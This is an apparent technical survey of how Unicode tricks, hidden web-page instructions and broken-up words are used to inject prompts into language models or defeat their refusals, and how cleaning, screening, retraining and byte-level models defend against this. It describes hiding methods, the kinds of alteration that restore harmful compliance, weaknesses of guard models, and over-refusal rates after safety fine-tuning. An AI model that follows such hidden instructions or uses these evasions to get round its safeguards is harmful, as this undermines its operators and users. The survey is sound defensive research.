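| HTML comments and other ways of hiding text from readers | Delivery |
| Instructions in an image or a recording | The words are construction, the medium is delivery |

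A reader can miss both a zero-width character and white-on-white text, but they are different kinds of attack because only the zero-width character changes the text that the model receives. One attack can combine both kinds, for example by putting an imitation control token in an HTML comment.

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 public collections. About 35% imitated a trusted source and 5% obscured the text. Among 4,000 attacks sampled from a competition where people attacked a defended email assistant, the shares were 76% and 69%. The first category includes fake conversations as well as control tokens, and the second includes translations and reworded text as well as unusual characters.

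Hidden instructions are rare on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. After reviewing the matches to remove articles and tutorials about prompt injection, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

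| Where the instruction was | Injections |
|---|---|
| Headers that a server sends before the page | 7,887 |
| Data meant for search engines and other software | 1,996 |
| Comments in the code | 675 |
| Page titles and descriptions | 221 |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 |

The first four rows make up 70% of the total, and Khodayari and colleagues count all of them as invisible because a browser does not display them as part of the page. The researchers later loaded the pages that had instructions in ordinary elements, and found that 2,703 of these instructions were hidden and 236 were visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. Many pages used several hiding methods, and the most common were matching the text to its background (2,397 cases), covering it with something else (1,860) and placing it outside the visible area (1,802).

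The search matched exact phrases, so it would have missed unfamiliar wording and phrases with unusual characters inside them. It also did not measure how often pages contain forged control tokens. Many of the instructions it found were attempts by site owners to detect AI programs or keep them away from the site's content, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages, each in four formats, and counted how often a model followed the hidden instruction.

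| Format of the page | Followed the instruction | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |

Removing the markup made the instructions more effective, probably because it removed the signs that they were hidden. Small open models were the most affected, following 8% of the instructions in plain text. The low rates for HTML and full responses are partly misleading, because these formats were often too long for a model to process. The snapshot rarely had this problem and still preserved some of the page's structure, so its 1.1% rate is better evidence that markup can help a model recognise an instruction it should ignore.

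## What cleaning and screening the input can fix

Software can handle unusual characters before a model receives them, either by cleaning the text (rewriting it) or by screening it (flagging text that looks abnormal). Both methods take little compute and leave the model unchanged.

How much cleaning is likely to help depends on why the characters cause harm. If the only cause is that programs read the same text differently, cleaning it once for all of them should be enough, because they will all start from the same characters. If the cause is broken-up words, cleaning helps only where it rejoins them, and a cleaner that looks for odd characters will miss an ordinary space inside a word. If the effect depends on what a model has learned about each character, cleaning should end the effect of any badly learned characters it deletes, but not of those it leaves in place.

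### A cleaning sequence

A typical sequence has four steps. The example phrase "fine coat" contains a ligature, a Cyrillic о, a zero-width space (shown as ^) and two ordinary spaces (shown as ␣).

| Step | Text afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ﬁne␣␣cо^at | |
| 1. Map look-alikes | ﬁne␣␣co^at | Cyrillic о becomes Latin o |
| 2. Normalise | fine␣␣co^at | The ligature becomes f and i |
| 3. Remove invisible characters | fine␣␣coat | The zero-width space disappears |
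| 4. Collapse spaces | fine␣coat | Two spaces become one |

The first step replaces look-alike letters using a list of pairs, such as Cyrillic а and Latin a. Normalisation cannot make these replacements because it treats the two as different letters. The step misses any look-alike not on the list, and it can damage genuine Russian text. If the list covers с and о but not н, the word сон ("dream") becomes a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters, which a tokeniser is likely to break up.

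NFKC normalisation turns ligatures, full-width letters and mathematical letters into ordinary ones. *DeBERTa-ConPara*, an October 2026 study of software that detects AI-written text, also deletes all combining marks at this step, so é becomes e. This removes accents added to ordinary English words, which NFKC alone would keep.

The third step in the same study deletes all Unicode format characters, including zero-width spaces, joiners, tag characters and direction controls. Unicode classes variation selectors as combining marks, so a cleaner that keeps accents needs a separate rule to remove the selectors. It also needs a rule for backspaces, which are control characters.

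Deleting direction controls makes the screen show the letters in their stored order, which is the order the model reads. If someone stored the letters in the wrong order and used the controls to display them correctly, the cleaned text is scrambled for both the reader and the model.

The last step comes after normalisation because NFKC turns several unusual kinds of space into ordinary ones. The step cannot remove a single space inside a word, because "now here" and "nowhere" are both normal English and the characters don't show which one the writer meant.

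Most emoji pass through all four steps unchanged because they are visible symbols with their own meanings. These steps would therefore do little to counter the emoji that misled safety judges in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

### Unicode's own method and the order of the steps

The Unicode Consortium warns that the advice in its older security report may conflict with its newer standards. The current standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), contains a method for testing whether two names, such as web addresses or usernames, look alike. It turns each name into a *skeleton*:

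1. Separate letters from their accents.
2. Delete the characters that software normally leaves out of the display, such as joiners and variation selectors.
3. Replace each remaining character with a fixed representative of its group of look-alikes.
4. Separate letters and accents again, in case the replacements contain any.

Two names X and Y count as confusable if

skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y).

Where direction matters, the method first puts the characters into the order in which a screen would show them.

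Skeletons are only for comparison, and the Unicode Consortium says that software should not display them. Making a skeleton replaces the digit 1 with a small l, and m with rn, so "Room 11" becomes "Roorn ll". A model that received skeletons would get broken-up words even from ordinary English. A filter can use skeletons safely if it compares those of incoming words with those of the words it is looking for, and then passes on the original text. This stops look-alikes from misleading the filter, but the model still receives them.

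The consortium's method separates accents before it maps look-alikes, while *DeBERTa-ConPara* does the reverse. The order matters for letters such as the Russian ё, a Cyrillic е with two dots. Separating the accents first lets the mapping step replace the е with a Latin e. Mapping first misses ё unless the look-alike list has a separate entry for it, and removing the dots afterward then leaves a Cyrillic е in the text.

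One way to catch such mistakes is to run the cleaner twice. A good cleaner f is idempotent, which means that the second run changes nothing:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

*DeBERTa-ConPara* describes its sequence as idempotent, meaning that a second run changes nothing. This can be true only if its list includes letters like ё. Otherwise, the first run would leave an е that the second run would replace.

Lowercasing text before mapping look-alike characters can also lose information, so a project described in a blog post by paultendo does the mapping first. A capital I looks like a small l in many fonts, so "coaI" can pass for "coal". Mapping first turns it into "coal", but lowercasing first gives "coai", which no longer resembles the word.

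Invisible characters also interfere with normalisation. NFC cannot join an e to its accent if a zero-width space stands between them, so a cleaner that keeps accents should normalise again after deleting invisible characters. The filter has to check the text after the last step. Otherwise, another program could delete a zero-width space from the middle of "fine" and restore the word after the filter has let the message through.

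### Cleaning text for an AI-text detector

*DeBERTa-ConPara* provides the most detailed measurements of the effect of cleaning. The researchers trained a classifier on about 1.55 million texts, half written by people and half by AI. They tested it on 672,000 texts from RAID, a public benchmark that includes versions of its texts altered with look-alike letters, zero-width spaces, misspellings, paraphrases and other changes. RAID's AI texts come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so the scores do not measure how well a detector recognises current AI writing.

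The researchers varied whether they cleaned the training texts and whether they cleaned the test texts. Each score is the share of AI texts the detector caught with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

| Training texts | Test texts | All AI texts | Unaltered AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% |
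| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% |

In both cases, cleaning the test texts helped and cleaning the training texts hurt. The detector worked best when it was trained on the original texts and run on cleaned ones.

Cleaning the training texts did harm because it removed useful examples. Once the cleaner had reversed a look-alike character or removed a zero-width space, the altered text matched its original, and the deduplication software discarded it. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4%. The detector was therefore trained without these alterations and on fewer texts overall, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

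Nearly all the differences came from two kinds of alteration:

| Training texts | Test texts | Look-alikes caught | Zero-width spaces caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 97.0% | 97.0% |

In the last row, the detector did as well on the altered texts as on the unaltered ones, because the cleaner had restored the originals. Cleaning the test texts lowered the score slightly, by 0.09 to 0.24 points, on nine of RAID's twelve categories.

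The paper attributes most of the improvement in this second table to training on altered texts. But either remedy alone achieves most of what the two achieve together, so the attribution depends on which is counted first. Cleaning the test texts added 15.0 points for the detector trained on cleaned texts and only 2.8 for the one trained on the originals.

Cleaning also helped Fast-DetectGPT, an older detector that uses a different tokeniser and was not trained on examples of human and AI writing. The researchers measured how often it scored a random AI text above a random human one, where guessing would give 50%. Cleaning raised this from 60% to 88% for zero-width spaces and from 68% to 87% for look-alikes, but made little difference for the other alterations.

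The smaller differences between the four versions may be due to chance. Each version comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.7 points on this measure. All the texts were in English.

Cleaning completely removed the effect for two kinds of character, which fits the view that programs process the same text differently. The results also show that a model can learn to handle such characters without cleaning. But a cleaner can reverse both alterations exactly, so these results do not show whether cleaning is enough when the alteration is an ordinary space.

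### Altered letters and inserted spaces

Li and colleagues tested that case. They took harmful requests that a model had stopped refusing once the wording was altered, corrected the text automatically, and counted how often the model went back to refusing. An asterisk marks a figure based on three or fewer prompts.

| Model | Digits in place of letters | Random capitals | Spaces inside words | Combination |
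|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 80% | 33%* | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100%* | 100% | 0%* | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 80% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 77% | 75% | 0% | 55% |

Correcting the text restored 60 to 100% of refusals when the alteration had changed letters or capitals. When the alteration had put spaces inside words, correction restored no refusals on four of the five models. The figures for spaces on Gemma and Llama are too uncertain to mean much, so three models gave a clear result.

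The word-breaking view predicts this result. The inserted spaces are ordinary characters that every program reads the same way, so a cleaner has no differences in interpretation to remove. The words stay broken, and the refusals do not return.

A spelling corrector or another language model could rejoin the words from context. That goes beyond cleaning, because the program has to guess what the writer meant and can guess wrong. Even turning digits back into letters takes some guessing, since a rule that turns every 4 into an A would change "4 eggs" into "A eggs".

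### Screening by characters per token

Screening avoids the problem of reconstructing a text, because it only has to notice that something is unusual. A guard model can do this by judging the meaning of a request, but that requires running a second model. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, proposed a much cheaper test that uses the tokeniser alone:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

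Tokens for ordinary English mostly cover several characters each, while unfamiliar strings break into shorter pieces, which lowers the ratio.

One of their examples is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits it into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. When a simple cipher replaces every letter with another, the passage keeps its length but takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so the screen passes the original and flags the enciphered version.

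Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts, each in its original form and in five encoded forms. They report accuracy instead of separate detection and false-alarm rates, but the accuracy sets a limit on both. For each encoding, half the texts were ordinary and half were encoded. An accuracy of 99.6% means the screen misjudged 0.4% of all the texts. Even if every mistake was a false alarm, the screen wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the ordinary texts.

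| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy on four of the five encodings | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | about 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | about 1.2% |

The share of encoded texts that the screen missed has the same upper limit. On each tokeniser, four different encodings gave exactly the same accuracy, which suggests that most of the mistakes came from wrongly flagging the same ordinary prompts each time. The fifth encoding, reversed text, was slightly harder to detect, with an accuracy of 99.1 to 99.7%. Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing, so the method may do somewhat worse on new text.

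A false-alarm rate of 0.8% can still be a problem if encoded messages are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million messages are encoded and the screen catches all of them. It would also flag about 8,000 of the 999,000 ordinary messages, so only one flagged message in nine would be encoded.

The method is also less suited to detecting a few broken words in an otherwise normal message. A message of 300 characters and 65 tokens has a ratio of 4.6. If eight inserted spaces each add two tokens, the ratio falls only to 308 / 81 ≈ 3.8, well above every threshold in the table. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest applying the test to short stretches of text, such as five tokens at a time, and give one partly encoded message as an example. They do not report how often this causes false alarms. Names, prices and chemical formulas might cause them regularly.

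The tests did not include emoji or invisible characters. Going by its formula, the screen would probably detect heavy use of variation selectors, because a letter followed by a selector that takes four tokens is two characters in five tokens, a ratio of only 0.4.

### Languages that need many tokens

The same calculation works poorly for languages that a tokeniser cuts into small pieces. The Odia sentence in Shravan's comparison has 37 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser splits it into 99 tokens, or about 0.4 characters per token. Even Shravan's own tokeniser, which needs 21 tokens, reaches only about 1.8. A threshold set on English would flag the sentence with either tokeniser.

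Zychlinski and Kainan found the same problem with Chinese and Arabic. Their solution is to run the text through GPT-2's tokeniser as well, because it tends to split the characters of other scripts into incomplete pieces. Decoded separately, each piece produces at least one character, often the replacement character �. They add up the lengths of the decoded pieces and divide by the length of the text:

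ratio = total length of the separately decoded tokens / length of the text

The ratio is exactly 1 for ordinary English. The Chinese question 你好吗 ("how are you?") has three characters but six GPT-2 tokens, so its ratio is at least 6 / 3 = 2. When the ratio is above 1, the low number of characters per token may therefore come from the script rather than an encoding. A working system would need some margin, since a rare symbol in an English message can also raise the ratio slightly above 1.

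This keeps the screen from flagging every message in Chinese or Arabic, but it gives no way to screen those messages. Zychlinski and Kainan leave out encoded text in these scripts, citing a lack of evidence that attacks using it work.

### The cost to legitimate text

Cleaning can damage ordinary writing in ways that tests on English text would not reveal. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a six-letter Persian word that means "a letter" when it contains a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" when it does not. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without the same character. In Sinhala, removing the zero-width joiner from the name of Sri Lanka changes the shape of "Sri" so much that the consortium calls the result unacceptable. A cleaner that deletes all format characters, as *DeBERTa-ConPara* does, would damage all three.

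A cleaner could be more selective by following the consortium's rules for names, which allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and either kind of joiner in certain consonant clusters in Indic scripts. Latin letters do not connect in this way, so the cleaner would delete a joiner from the middle of an English word but keep it in a Persian one. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, but the rules also allow it in many others where it makes no visible difference.

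They also do not cover emoji. A family emoji can consist of several people linked by zero-width joiners, and deleting the joiners leaves a row of separate people. The flag of England is a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell out a region code, as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains on its security blog. Deleting all tag characters would turn it into a plain black flag.

A cleaner could keep each variation selector that directly follows a suitable character and remove the rest. According to a 2026 document from the Unicode Consortium, the standard defined a variation sequence as two characters but had no clear rule for several selectors in a row or for a selector with no character before it.

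Deleting combining marks does even more damage outside English. The Japanese が ("ga") consists of か ("ka") and a voicing mark, so it would turn into か. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") would lose the sign that joins two of its consonants. These marks are part of normal spelling, so no simple rule can remove them safely. *DeBERTa-ConPara* leaves open whether its method would work in other scripts.

A system can reduce these losses by cleaning only the filter's copy of the text and giving the model the original. But the filter and the model then read different texts, which cleaning was meant to prevent. For control strings, nameless tokenisation avoids this trade-off because it leaves the message intact.

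Another option is to reveal unusual characters instead of deleting them. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, argues that screens where people approve text for a model should show the exact stored characters.

### What providers say they remove

The major AI companies have published little about which characters they delete before text reaches their models. AWS warns that language models can read and act on hidden tag characters, but notes that removing these characters would stop some flag emoji from displaying properly.

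Google declined to act on one report of the problem. According to BeyondMachines, the security company FireTail told Google in September 2025 that invisible characters could carry instructions to its Gemini assistant, and Google classified this as social engineering (manipulating people) rather than a software fault. Google may have changed its approach since then.

This lack of information also makes experiments on commercial models harder to interpret. For example, if OpenAI removed tag characters before they reached GPT-5.2, the near-zero rate Graves measured would not show how the model behaves without that filter.

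## What retraining the model or replacing the tokeniser can fix

If a cleaner cannot safely remove a space from the middle of a word, developers can instead retrain the model or change its tokeniser. Researchers disagree about which is needed. Steger and colleagues recommend training on varied segmentations, which leaves the tokeniser unchanged. Altıntaş and colleagues argue that the tokeniser's design affects robustness more than a model's size or training does, so retraining would achieve less.

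### Training models to refuse broken-up requests

Li and colleagues tested retraining most directly, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a given reply to each prompt. Preference training uses a better and a worse reply to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the better one. In their tests, the better reply was a refusal, and the worse one was a harmful reply the model had given to an altered prompt.

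The researchers trained 55 versions of the five models from their earlier experiments. They varied the training method, the number of examples (usually 200, 500 or 1,000) and whether half of the examples were ordinary helpful conversations. For some versions, they also altered half of the harmful prompts as the attack does, for example by inserting spaces or capitalising letters at random. Their scan of public safety data had found no text altered in these ways.

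They then attacked each version with 200 HarmBench requests, trying up to 200 random alterations of each request. They counted an attack as successful if Gemini classified the reply as at least partly harmful. To measure over-refusal, they used 250 requests from the public XSTest set that look dangerous but are harmless.

Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate and then the over-refusal rate. The trained versions used at most 1,000 examples, including altered prompts.

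| Model | Original | Preference training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% / 6.0% | 18.0% / 5.6% | 1.5% / 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% / 7.2% | 35.5% / 7.2% | 6.0% / 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% / 11.2% | 28.0% / 10.8% | 30.5% / 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% / 4.4% | 11.0% / 3.6% | 8.5% / 32.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% / 8.0% | 11.0% / 8.0% | 7.5% / 13.6% |

Fine-tuning nearly stopped the attacks on Gemma and Llama, but both models then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Li and colleagues also count Mistral as a success, although it too refused more harmless requests and the success rate of attacks on it fell by only 4.5 points. They warn that differences below 10 points are no larger than the disagreement between their AI judges.

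Preference training kept over-refusal low but gave no reliable protection. Its best result was a 7-point drop on Mistral. Four more runs on a smaller set of 438 pairs gave rates of 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%, the last slightly worse than before training. Larger sets did not help the other models tested. Three runs averaged 35.8% on Llama and 12.7% on Qwen-2.5-7B, close to or above the original rates.

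### Telling repair from refusing everything

A lower attack success rate can mean that a model recognises broken words, or only that it refuses more requests of every kind. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues inserted spaces into 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Among the requests the model had leaned towards refusing, they counted how often the spaces flipped its first-token preference to complying.

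These gaps in refusal score are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the gap before and after the spaces, and a positive gap means that the model leans towards refusing.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | +5 → −3 (flips) | +1 → −2 (flips) |
| Repaired model | +5 → +3 | +1 → −2 (flips) |
| Model that refuses everything | +15 → +7 | +11 → +8 |

Repair makes the spaces less damaging to harmful requests only. A model that refuses everything has a higher gap on both kinds of request, so neither flips. The measured flip rates before and after fine-tuning were:

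| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% → 6% | 100% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% → 10% | 68% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% → 22% | 96% → 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% → 36% | 77% → 44% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 79% → 55% | 64% → 67% |

Only Qwen-3-4B shows the pattern of repair, and its attack success rate barely changed. The test is also new, and Li and colleagues say it still needs outside validation.

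The paper concludes that adding the missing broken text to the training data is necessary but not sufficient, though its results cast some doubt on whether it is necessary. On Llama, fine-tuning without altered prompts lowered the flip rate on harmful requests by 49 points, compared with 55 when the training included them, and over-refusal was almost the same (67.6% without them and 66.8% with them). One version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained only on clean text also showed the pattern of repair, although the margins of error were wide. Most of the change seems to have come from training on refusals, whether or not the words were broken.

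### What the training method could not test

All 55 versions used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them:

new weights = W + BA

W is a table of original weights, and B and A are two much thinner tables whose product has the same shape as W. Li and colleagues used a rank of 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the about 16.8 million in the full table.

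Training all the weights, or including broken text from the start of safety training, might work better, so the experiment shows only that a small, late correction failed on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### A guard model or written reasoning instead

Li and colleagues also tried defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. One was Llama Guard 3, a guard model that checked each prompt before the main model saw it. Another added a reminder to behave responsibly to the system prompt. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were:

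| Defence | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 7.2% |
| Preference training | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 66.8% |
| Reminder in the system prompt | 11.0% | 25.6% |
| Guard model on the input | 10.0% | 8.0% |

The guard model did nearly as well as fine-tuning and added only 0.8 points of over-refusal. On Mistral it lowered the attack success rate from 35% to 7%, again adding 0.8 points of over-refusal. This requires running a second model with 8 billion parameters. Guard models also have weaknesses, as Wei and colleagues found with emoji and Geh and colleagues found with unusual segmentations.

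SmoothLLM, a published defence that takes a majority vote over several randomly altered copies of a prompt, is harder to judge. On Mistral, attacks succeeded on 20.2% of the 104 requests that the model refused in their plain form. The defence never processed the other 96 requests, and counting them as successful attacks raises the rate to 58.5% of all 200. Neither figure can be fairly compared with the undefended model's 35%, which comes from judging every reply.

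Written reasoning needs no retraining either. It cut Qwen-3-4B's harmful answers from 5.5% to 1.5%, an improvement that retraining had not achieved on this model, and 99% of the refusals followed reasoning that explicitly discussed safety. However, instructing Llama to analyse requests did not help.

### Training on varied segmentations

Li and colleagues altered the text of their training prompts. Another approach keeps the text and varies only the tokens. The number of possible segmentations grows exponentially with the length of a text, as Zheng and colleagues note, so training can only sample them. Steger and colleagues started from an existing method called StochasTok, which works as follows:

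1. Cut the training text into its usual tokens.
2. Pick a token at random and replace it with two smaller tokens from the list that spell the same text.
3. Repeat until the number of splits reaches a chosen share of the original number of tokens.
4. Train the model to give the same answer as before.

In the toy list, "steam" could become s·team and then s·tea·m. An older method, BPE-dropout, produces similar splits by skipping some merges at random.

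StochasTok splits one token into two at each step, so it produces some segmentations more often than others and cannot reach all of them. In one example, the token list contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", so StochasTok can never produce re·vol·ution. Steger and colleagues therefore developed a version that picks with equal probability from all segmentations with a given number of splits.

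They tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on word puzzles with each method, and then tested it on the usual segmentation and on random ones.

| Segmentation in training | Splits per original token | Accuracy, usual segmentation | Change on random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual only | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
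| Equal probability | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| Equal probability | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 points |
| Equal probability | 1 | 94.8% | +2.8 points |

One split for every two tokens was enough to remove almost all the loss. Accuracy on ordinary text did not fall, and the finished model runs as fast as before because it goes back to the usual segmentation. Equal probabilities mattered more against segmentations chosen to mislead the model, where they produced the 69.6% accuracy mentioned earlier.

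Ten solved examples in the prompt also helped a larger Llama model without retraining. Its accuracy on randomly segmented puzzles was 70.3% when the examples used the usual tokens and 81.8% when StochasTok had split them.

Steger and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage for a simplified model with one layer. If an attacker can change up to k tokens, the output can move by at most a constant times √k, so allowing four times as many changes doubles the limit. The constant depends on the size of the model's weights. They found that varied training brought the internal representations of different segmentations closer together, but they did not prove that it makes the constant smaller.

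Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on when developers use the method. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) reports that BPE-dropout usually worked best when used in both pre-training and fine-tuning. When it was used only in fine-tuning, it helped slightly at best, and with little training data it could do worse than ordinary tokenisation.

Retraining can also make a model worse on ordinary text. In *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026), BPE-dropout made a model 1.40% worse at its normal token size, and training on several token sizes made it 3.44% worse. With much smaller tokens, the model trained on several sizes did best, scoring 1.46 bits per byte, against 1.93 with BPE-dropout and 2.37 with ordinary training (lower is better).

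A model may not need to see broken tokens in training to become robust to them. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that changing characters disturbed the token sequence about 6 to 10 times as much as changing words. Training on text with altered characters lowered a model's sensitivity to character changes from 0.30 to 0.17, but training on text with altered words lowered it just as much.

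None of these experiments measured refusals. Steger and colleagues tested only question answering, so nobody yet knows whether safety training on varied segmentations would avoid the over-refusal that Li and colleagues found.

### Changing the token list

Choosing better tokens is a less drastic change than giving them up. *LiteToken* (2026) removes pieces left over from merging, like "ea" in the toy list. With a misspelling or other rare input added to questions, Qwen-3-8B lost 1.78% with its original list and 0.82% with the shortened one. Both losses are small, so there was little damage for the shortened list to repair in this test.

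Altıntaş and colleagues' most robust model also used multi-letter tokens. Its tokeniser, TokenMonster, has 32,000 tokens learned from English alone and limits how many ways the same word can be split. Across all their changes to the text, the model lost an average of 17% of its accuracy, compared with 24% across all 14 models. However, it answered only 76% of the unaltered questions correctly, compared with an average of 84%.

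### Models that read bytes

The most thorough change is to feed the model single bytes. ByT5, which Google researchers published in 2022, does this with a vocabulary of 259 tokens. It always receives "steam" as five bytes, so an inserted character has no merge to block.

The drawback is that the same text takes more tokens. In Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison, ByT5 used 4.40 tokens per English word and 7.72 per Farsi word, while GPT-4o's tokeniser used 1.24 and 1.93. Standard models compare each token with the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length in tokens. Four times as many tokens need about sixteen times as many comparisons.

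Later designs shorten the sequence inside the model by grouping bytes into patches. Early versions from 2022 used patches of a fixed size, and later ones such as BLT and H-Net let the model or a helper program decide where each patch ends. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted an existing model, Olmo 3 7B, to such a design:

1. Each byte gets an embedding, and a small network adds information from the bytes before it.
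2. Another small network gives each byte a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, a patch ends there.
3. The numbers for the last byte of each patch stand for the whole patch.
4. The large model, which does most of the work, processes the patches.
5. A final small network turns the result back into predictions of single bytes.

Bolmo still depends on the old tokens. It learned to place its boundaries where Olmo's tokeniser would, and it adds to each byte the embedding of the longest old token that ends there. With the toy list, the last byte of "steam" would get the embedding of "steam", but only that of "m" if an emoji stood after the t. An inserted character could therefore still break up a word for Bolmo. Minixhofer and colleagues say that a larger first network could replace the old embeddings.

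### Which problems remain

Reading bytes removes only the problems that come from merged tokens.

| Problem | Single bytes | Learned patches |
|---|---|---|
| An inserted character blocks merges | Gone | Patch boundaries may move instead |
| The same text has several segmentations | Gone | The model chooses one, and a user cannot set it directly |
| A merged token joins part of one character to another character | Gone | Gone, unless the model keeps old token embeddings |
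| The model writes incomplete characters | Remains | Remains |
| Look-alike letters | Remain | Remain |
| Invisible characters | Remain | Remain |
| Unfamiliar sequences of bytes | Remain | Remain |

A model that reads bytes still receives different input for a Latin a and a Cyrillic а, and a zero-width space adds the three bytes E2 80 8B. Like a model with ordinary tokens, the model has to learn that these differences seldom matter. Firestone and colleagues' proof about invalid UTF-8 output also applies, because no byte above 7F is a character by itself.

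The tests mostly bear this out. These are relative losses in accuracy from Altıntaş and colleagues' experiment:

| Change | ByT5 | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors in English | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Look-alike letters in English | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Zero-width characters in Chinese | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Zero-width characters in Farsi | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Styled Unicode letters in English | 0.58 | 0.59 |

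ByT5 handled misspellings better than average but had no advantage on styled letters, where the tokeniser that applies NFKC lost only 0.09. With zero-width characters, ByT5 did better than average in Chinese and worse than average in Farsi. The comparison may slightly understate how well byte-level models can perform, because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, which amounted to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 467 for the model with GPT-4o's tokeniser.

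Byte models had a clearer advantage on a programming test. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compared 7-billion-parameter models on coding problems before and after changing details such as spacing or function names without changing the meaning.

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 32.9 | 14.9 | 45% |
| Bytes | 26.2 | 18.7 | 71% |
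| Trained mostly on tokens, partly on bytes | 32.9 | 19.1 | 58% |

The byte model scored lower on the original problems but did better on the altered ones. The mixed model matched the best score on both, which suggests that developers may not have to choose between accuracy and robustness. Changes in spacing and indentation caused the largest gap between the models. None of the four kinds of change involved unusual Unicode characters.

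A newer byte-level design in *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) averaged 29.0% on multiple-choice questions with and without altered characters, while a standard Transformer averaged 27.7%. Guessing would score 25%, so both models did too poorly for the difference to mean much.

Like the studies of varied segmentations, these studies did not test refusals. A model that reads bytes might still learn to refuse a request only when the dangerous word is spelled the usual way.

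### Turning a finished model into a byte model

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making an ordinary BPE model predict bytes without retraining it. The method addresses a problem that occurs when a prompt ends in the middle of a token. If a user types "Hello wor", OLMo 2 gives the continuation "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because its tokeniser never splits "world" there. After "Hello" alone, the token for "world" has a probability of 0.03.

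The method considers every token sequence the tokeniser could produce for a text starting with the prompt, and adds up the probabilities of those that continue with the same byte. This takes only 0.72 extra tokens of computation per prompt on average.

The method removes the fixed boundary at the end of the prompt, but the model still reads the rest of the prompt in its usual tokens, so an emoji in the middle of an earlier word would do the same damage as before. Altıntaş and colleagues found that similar techniques brought only limited improvement on their altered questions.

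### Speed and use in practice

Bolmo shows that grouping bytes into learned patches can avoid most of the slowdown from long byte sequences. The model generates about 125 bytes per second and reads a 72,000-byte prompt in about 1 second, compared with about 150 bytes per second and 0.8 seconds for Olmo 3. It becomes faster than Olmo 3 when patches average more than about 6.6 bytes, but its accuracy falls as patches grow.

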